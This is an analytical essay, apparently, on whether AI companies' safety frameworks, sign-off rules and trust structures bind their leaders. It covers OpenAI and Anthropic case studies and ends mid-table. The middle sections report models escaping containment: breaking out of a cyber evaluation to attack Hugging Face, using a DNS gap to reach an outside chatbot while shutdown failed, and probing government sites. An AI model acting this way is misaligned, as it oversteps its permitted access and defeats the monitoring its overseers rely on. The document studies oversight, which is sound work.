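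- Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting.
- In 2023, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint board's review. She checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

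When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test in India to The New York Times in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that it had tested an early version of the model there without the joint board's prior approval. At trial, Altman attributed his former directors' complaints to misunderstandings.

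The Indian test is the best established of the three cases because Microsoft admitted skipping the review. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own leaders, since Microsoft ran the test. The other two accounts come largely from people who wanted Altman gone, though Toner's rests on documents and not just her memory of a conversation. If those accounts are accurate, all three are cases of bypass or attempted bypass, in which people acted or spoke as if the joint board had agreed or had no say, rather than openly defying it.

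A stricter approval rule would not have helped much here. The directors needed a routine way to see approvals, such as a copy of every decision sent straight to them, so that catching a missing approval didn't depend on Toner's persistence or a chance meeting in a hallway.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team said the team had finished the tests, but that this wasn't the best way to do them.

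By then OpenAI had a written rule in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" for risk after safeguards. The framework didn't set a minimum time for testing. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the first results, based on incomplete data, had cleared the model, but that a later analysis found it too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. The report OpenAI published on the model in August 2024 rated persuasion as only just "medium", which the framework allowed.

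GPT-4o qualified for release if OpenAI's final rating was right, which is disputed. But leadership approved the model on evidence that the testers thought was thin. Leadership formally followed the sign-off rule, and the rule did not delay the release. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that safety staff asked for more time. If they did, leadership overrode them.

A chief executive who sets the launch date can easily weaken a sign-off by leaving less time for tests, which limits what the approver can find out. Suppose a full month of tests would catch a certain flaw 80% of the time and a one-week version would catch it 40% of the time (both figures are invented). Moving the date forward so that only the one-week version fits raises the chance of missing the flaw from 20% to 60%, and the company still complies with its rule. A framework could prevent this by specifying how long the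 tests must run, or by letting the testers decide when they have finished.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for significant new models. It told TechCrunch in April that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card once the model became generally available.

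Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that it contained little detail and didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller report followed at the end of April. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, though only after the public release.

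This case is hard to classify as a leader getting round a rule, because no known evidence suggests that anyone at Google skipped an internal approval. But the proof came late, so for three weeks nobody outside the company could check whether its approval process had worked. Google avoided an outright breach by treating a model that the public could already use as not yet fully released, which critics saw as bypassing the promise.

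OpenAI faced a similar dispute over definitions in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself that OpenAI's framework required for models with such strong hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had written the rule, and it also interpreted the rule as it prepared to release the model.

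### Two delays at OpenAI's safety committee

The best evidence that a sign-off rule can hold comes from the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions the committee asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed a model. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

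These delays probably count as cases of constraint. A committee has no reason to request a delay unless someone planned to release the model earlier, and the requests came from people whose written role was to make them. Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, but he was under oath, and OpenAI's records could have disproved his testimony.

The delays he described may still have been fairly easy for OpenAI to accept. He didn't say publicly which models the committee delayed, or for how long. A lack of pushback could mean that leaders respect the committee's power, or that it asked only for delays they could tolerate. A two-day wait for a missing test result is much easier to accept than a month's wait while a rival launches. The informal delays are perhaps more interesting, since a committee that can hold up its review until it gets an answer doesn't have to accuse anyone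 of wrongdoing.

The committee's capacity is also in doubt. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has dedicated staff. The committee can stop a release only if it notices a problem in what OpenAI gives it, or knows what to ask for.

### When the danger comes before release

Most sign-off rules apply when a model is released, but OpenAI's worst known failure happened during testing. In July 2026, its models broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With no launch to approve, the decisions that mattered were about whether to keep the test running, and fairly junior people may have made them.

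Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. The monitoring of models' written reasoning didn't run on these tests. It isn't public whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this beforehand.

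The company's rules seem not to have made anyone stop, but none of this shows a chief executive overriding a safety officer. A milder form of the same gap appeared elsewhere at OpenAI that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

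### The August pause

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

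The Preparedness Framework affected OpenAI's decision on Astra. For most dangers it requires safeguards before release, but for a Critical model it also requires them during development, whatever the company's launch plans. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Leadership could have ordered more tests and waited for a clearer answer, but it treated a doubtful result as enough to apply the rule and acted one night after reaching that conclusion.

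A second announcement on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), went further. It disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and feedback, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

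This wider pause looks more like a choice. OpenAI cited both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons, and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. The burden was real in either case. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August.

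Not For Private Gain was more critical of the same episode. In their account, the framework commits OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches the Critical level, and to specify suitable safeguards before a model gets there. OpenAI hadn't specified those safeguards when Astra arrived. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, still without an updated framework, under safeguards it had put together over the preceding weeks.

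In August, OpenAI announced only that Astra might be Critical, and it added safeguards during development. By September, Not For Private Gain notes, the company had designated the model as Critical, and it still planned to release it soon. The rule held in part, because it slowed work on Astra, but when it would have required something harder, leadership decided for itself what was safe enough.

### The September pause

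A few weeks later, OpenAI's new rules met another escape. Under the August procedure, if monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. On 20 September this happened:

1. A research model working on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot.
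2. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
3. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later.
4. The automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The 30-minute rule seems to be meant for cases like a model reaching the internet. If it applied to this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours. As far as anyone knows, no leader had a launch to protect that evening, which suggests that written rules can also fail for ordinary reasons.

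OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, although the rule required it to stop only the affected work. TechSpot reported that OpenAI would start a new training run rather than resume training the escaped model. The company promised to resume the paused work "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

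No published document appears to have required a pause of this breadth, and OpenAI's leaders decided when they were confident enough to end it, so the pause was mostly self-restraint. It may also have served the company's interests. OpenAI announced it hours after admitting that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. A chief executive in that position might want a pause even if no safety officer had asked for one.

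### New vetoes and an off switch

OpenAI next wrote stronger rules for model training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a risk is acceptable.

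According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, the guidelines would also give a veto each to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers who run the training would be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

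Requiring three people to agree to a run, each with a veto, is on paper a big change from the advisory group, whose advice leadership can reject. If each of them would independently block a doubtful run 30% of the time, at least one would do so about 66% of the time. But they all work for the same chief executive, so their decisions would not be independent, and if they all follow his lead, the figure falls towards 30%. OpenAI described these as early guidelines and was still putting them into practice, so it isn't clear that anyone has used such a veto against Altman's wishes.

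In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model, which are research, use by staff, and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. These reviews close part of the gap exposed in the summer, because a model used by staff can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code long before customers see it. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

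The advisory group also gained the authority to make one kind of decision itself. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree about publishing it, the group decides. This power is modest, but a chief executive might well dislike it.

A central system called the Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. It would have saved little time on 20 September if the person who had to give the order was still deciding whether to give it. OpenAI's automatic stop for models that reach the internet matters more because it takes effect without anyone having to decide whether stopping is worth it, although people still decide when to start again.

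### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January without a public failure of this kind to prompt it. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted at least six weeks to reach it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

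He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects. So the company seems to have given up something it valued.

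But Amodei described a decision to adopt a higher standard, not an existing rule that Anthropic would otherwise have broken. Leadership chose the standard and then waited until Anthropic met it. The announcement doesn't show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer argued for this or Amodei wanted it all along. Without some sign that he wanted to start in November and someone stopped him, the delay is an example of voluntary restraint.

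January will be a better test if the security work runs late, because leadership would then have to wait longer, lower a standard it had just announced, or start without meeting it. For the test to work, someone at Anthropic would also need the authority to decide that the company hadn't met the standard, and Amodei would need to find that decision inconvenient.

### Grading companies from outside

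Several groups try to score how well companies keep their promises. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The 35 indicators covered six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−.

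These grades measure compliance only loosely, because they combine how good a company's promises are with how well it seems to keep them. A company with strict rules that it sometimes ignores could score the same as one with weak rules that it always follows. The reviewers also can't see who objected to a release. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, which may affect which practices it counts as good, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

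*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they were keeping the promises they made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, so some of those eleven may have had excellent security that they did not disclose.

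The critics at Not For Private Gain faced the same problem when they went through OpenAI's restructuring agreements line by line to check the 20 commitments. They rated eight as "presumed" met, mostly because they had found no sign of a breach. They rated five as met, three as potentially breached, and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The published protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, discussions with employees and the handling of disputes. The assessors could probably tell whether the automatic shutdown works. They would also need to see what the Safety Advisory Group recommended before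 each release, and what Altman did next, to judge whether the sign-off rules bind him.

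## Can leaders rewrite the safety rules that bind them?

In the Monday case, the chief executive could avoid breaking the safety framework by removing its biological testing requirement before he releases the model. The amendment procedure determines whether he can do this in a morning. A rule that a leader can change restrains him only to the extent that changing it takes time, attracts attention or needs the consent of someone who might refuse.

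### Who has to agree to a change

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The Trust can advise on a change but can't block it. Anthropic must publish each new version and list the differences in a changelog, but it may publish on the day a change takes effect, so it doesn't have to warn outsiders in advance. The changelog doesn't record how directors voted or what the Trust advised.

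OpenAI handles changes to its Preparedness Framework much as it handles releases. Under the 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. A change can therefore take effect at OpenAI without the board's prior approval, which Anthropic requires from its own board.

Both companies also keep a separate document for regulators, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Rewriting the voluntary policy doesn't remove a legal duty. But according to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, and OpenAI's leaders can change those promises most freely.

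To judge a change, it helps to know who had to agree to it, whether it tightened or loosened the rule, and how soon a model would have triggered the old version.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. A year later, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's exact terms. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without clearly having the right to. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and others weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

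Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, which is plausible, but in three of the four cases it responded by changing the rule. After missing a three-month deadline by three days, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed tests.

The table lists the main changes since then. An AI Safety Level is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards, with higher levels for more dangerous models.

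| Version | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive unaided triggers stricter safeguards | The same ability triggers more tests and faster preparation | Looser |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No threshold for speeding up AI research | A new threshold with required safeguards | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic defines the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds a model at the current one | No such promise | Looser |
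| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Security need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Public goals, regular risk reports and promises that depend on rivals | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic consults the Trust about outside reviewers | The Trust approves the reviewers and can request a review | Tighter |
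| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons: significant help with causing damage far beyond COVID-19 | The model can replace a scarce world-class specialist, for weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Threshold for automated research: progress twice as fast as expected without AI's help | Progress must also be twice as fast as the best earlier period | Looser |

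Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules about what it must do before going ahead, and tightened those about what it must disclose and who may check it. But it has loosened some disclosure rules too. Since July 2026, Anthropic must announce when it removes material from a public risk report, but it only has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance.

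### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

The security change of May 2025 took effect on the 14th, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the 22nd. Campos gives the gap as ten days. Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's first model to launch under the third safety level, whose security standard the company had just narrowed. The March change came 52 days before the same launch. Without it, Anthropic would have had to define its tests for the fourth level by the launch.

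Anthropic described the May change as a minor revision to a footnote. In its changelog, it justified the change by the danger involved, not by the deadline. For biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) than from theft, and that few employees were able to steal the model.

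This is a reasonable argument, although a single thief who published the model would give everyone an unguarded copy. The timing makes it less convincing. In October 2024, Anthropic had already considered which attackers the standard should cover, and had drawn the line elsewhere. In the changelog, the company doesn't mention learning anything about insiders in the following seven months. The directors had to approve the change, so leadership couldn't make it alone, but nobody has published evidence that any director resisted.

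### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with the current division between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

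Anthropic argued that pausing alone might only help careless rivals, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic had concluded from what it learned about its rivals and governments that the promise was a bad one to keep alone, which is different from discovering that the old safeguards were unnecessary.

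The timing of this change looks better than in May 2025, because no known launch depended on it. But Anthropic's models were getting close to its thresholds. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and it was already publishing a similar report.

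Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. In a narrow sense it hadn't, because it followed its amendment procedure and had warned in the 2025 version that it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. But that warning is weaker grounds for dropping the commitments before a rival does so than after. People who took jobs at Anthropic because of those commitments had reason to expect more than narrow compliance.

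### A threshold that moved as models approached it

The threshold for automated research is meant to mark the point at which AI dramatically speeds up its own development. To meet it under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026), progress had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". In July, Anthropic added a comparison with the fastest progress it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, and changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead".

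Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that growth in computing power has slowed, so models would improve fivefold in a year without AI's help, and that the best earlier rate was ninefold a year. April's wording requires a 25-fold improvement in a year (5 × 5). July's wording adds a second requirement of 81-fold (9 × 9). A year of 40-fold improvement would therefore satisfy April's wording but not July's.

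Anthropic's reason was that AI's help might only offset a slowdown elsewhere, in which case overall progress would be no faster than before and there would be less reason to expect it to speed up further. That seems right for a threshold about runaway acceleration. But the change took effect on 8 July, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

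Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it yet. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in November that it had, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The July version only made the test harder, so the case for a crossing would have been at least as strong under April's wording. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

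On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This counts in its favour, because it was preparing to sell shares at the time, and a company trying only to avoid the threshold could have waited for proof from current models.

But the admission required little of Anthropic. Under the current policy, a company at this threshold must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic also plans security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and tests of how its models behave. At a similar threshold, the 2025 version required Anthropic to put safeguards in place before continuing, so the February rewrite probably mattered far more than July's change of wording. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026)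 reported a pause in general releases 20 days after the admission, but the policy's plan for this threshold had left that choice to Anthropic's leaders.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set a "medium" limit that lasted until April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

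The comparison makes the change look somewhat larger than it was. The old score measured the danger that remained after safeguards, while the new label describes what the model can do before OpenAI adds them. A very capable model with excellent safeguards could have passed under either version. But OpenAI dropped the requirement to bring the remaining risk down to a named score, and leaders now decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

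OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a stronger requirement, with a clearer account of what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. An outside comparison, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organised and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and praised its attention to models that misbehave while only staff are using them. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

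OpenAI also stopped testing for persuasion under the framework. It would instead restrict political uses of its models through its terms of service and watch for violations. GPT-4o had come closest to failing in the persuasion category eleven months earlier. The new rule for "high" models soon became relevant as well, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and treated it as having high biological capability. Nobody outside leadership had to agree to the April changes, though the board could have reversed them.

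OpenAI began the next rewrite after a model had already reached a threshold. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that by 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI disclosed that Astra might be Critical, the company was preparing another version of the framework while its largest training run stayed on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also links the rewrite to Astra. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September under the existing framework (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

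On timing alone, this looks worse than any of Anthropic's changes. But the controls OpenAI announced in August were stricter than before, and pausing work to revise a rule is different from revising it to avoid a pause. This favourable reading weakened ten days after the announcement, when OpenAI restarted the run without finishing the revision.

Leaders can also change how a rule works without changing its wording, by reorganising the people who apply it. The reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2026 would be an example, but OpenAI disputes that account and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

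### When a rival goes first

Some clauses let a company relax its safeguards without amending its rules. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed and judge that its adjustment won't add meaningfully to it. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

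These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards quietly, but the last one sets a low minimum if the rival has hardly any safeguards. If several companies adopted such a clause, the least careful developer would strongly influence the standard for all of them. OpenAI's leaders also decide whether the clause applies, and they do so when a competitor's launch makes a lower standard most attractive.

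Anthropic's current policy ties its promises to rivals in the opposite way, by stating when their conduct obliges it to be more careful:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
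- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind or slightly ahead, which is roughly the Monday case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but its leaders would still make the decision.

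The policy adds a check that OpenAI's clause lacks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger its rivals already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the Trust a veto, whereas it only advises on changes to the policy. The check applies only if someone recognises that the comparison with rivals played "a major role", and the executives who approve the report are the first to judge that.

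### Correction or convenience?

The companies' best defence is that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good rules. Anthropic's first policy specified how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities, and how large a margin to leave before a threshold. Anthropic later found that such details went out of date and tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious. If it had kept every detail, staff would have spent time on poor tests just to comply. A policy that never changed would also be a bad sign.

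Still, someone who wants to release a model can always find a flaw in the rule that prevents it. The company's reasons help show whether it is correcting a mistake. A correction should rest on evidence about the danger or the safeguard, preferably evidence that the company lacked when it wrote the old rule. Anthropic's longer testing interval fits this description fairly well, because the company had seen over a year of practice how the shorter interval affected the quality of tests. The narrower security standard fits it less well. Dropping the promise to pause is harder to judge, because competition can change what a pause achieves, but it also gives the company more to lose by pausing.

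Anthropic's policy says it will try not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Anthropic also keeps old goals online, so readers can check whether it lowered a target before meeting it. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the February 2026 wording of a goal, due by January 2027, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as its paid outside testers. Anthropic reports that it met this goal in October. But the pledge covers the Roadmap, not the thresholds or promises in the rest of the policy.

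A company could make it harder to loosen safety rules for convenience by delaying when the looser rules apply. For example, tighter rules could take effect at once, while looser ones covered only models whose training began after the rules were published. Claude Opus 4 would then have had to meet the security standard that existed while Anthropic was building it. However, a company would sometimes have to spend several months following a rule it knew was mistaken. It could allow exceptions with the consent of someone who has no stake in the launch, but at both companies the leaders who want the exception would probably still help choose that person.

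## Can a body outside the company hold founders through its choice of directors?

Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation choose directors, so leadership is supervised partly by people the founders didn't choose. Founders should find these directors harder to win over. The Trust would not decide the Monday case itself, however. Its choice of directors would affect the outcome only if the safety officer lost her argument with the chief executive and enough directors then heard about it in time and took her side.

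### How the Trust works

The directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to put safety ahead of profit, but the people whose safety is at stake can't require them to, because shareholders normally elect the whole board. Anthropic says it added the Trust because of this lack of accountability.

Anthropic's outside lawyers described the design in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, write that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful soon, while few laws or norms yet limited the companies building it. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales, so they wanted an arrangement that still allowed profits for investors. The lawyers are a good source on what the founders intended, but less so on whether it works. (Berger and Simmerman's law firm also worked on Anthropic's 2026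 share sale.)

The original arrangement had four parts:

1. Anthropic chose the first trustees. The Trust has five places, meant for people with relevant expertise and no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.
2. Anthropic gave the Trust a special class of shares, Class T, whose holder elects some of the directors.
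3. The number of those directors would rise in stages. The Trust could choose one director out of five at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones.
4. Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about certain major decisions. Trustees can also request any information reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable effort.

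In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer who knows little has little control, so the trustees' rights to information matter. A right to request documents mostly helps trustees who already suspect something. The advance notices don't depend on suspicion, but they cover a limited set of events. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong based on the company's charter, gives two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The trustees wouldn't learn about an ordinary release from either notice.

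The Trust is also unusual in having a purpose instead of beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties. According to Morley and his co-authors, the company can enforce this Trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but the public cannot. Someone with the right to sue would probably want to if the trustees were too harsh on Anthropic, but would have less reason to if they were too lenient.

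The Trust has seldom filled all the board seats it has the right to fill. In February 2026 it gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, and it filled the fourth seat in April by choosing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned on 22 May, so the Trust's appointees had outnumbered the other directors for less than six weeks.

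### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Before the sale, the founders arranged to have extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes before, and that the aim was to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders.

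The company now has five kinds of share, which Anthropic sets out in its prospectus.

| Share | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| Class T (one share) | The Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
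| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |

The Trust chooses four of the company's directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three and decides most questions that go to shareholders. Before the listing, according to loops, ordinary shareholders elected two of those three, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of preferred shares, a class that start-ups typically sell to investors, elected the third, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The founders' share can now decide all three elections, so investors lost their seat in the listing, while the Trust kept its four.

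The founders can use their share only as a group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if a majority of them can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. The Amodeis therefore need at least two of the other five founders to agree with them. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

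Extra votes for founders are common. Lichtenberg, citing the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic differs in that its founders control the shareholders' vote but do not, on paper, control most of the board.

### A majority of one

If every director sides with whoever elected them, the Trust's four directors outvote the founders' three, but they lose that majority if one of them is absent or votes with the other side.

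| Situation | Votes on the Trust's side | Votes on the founders' side | Result |
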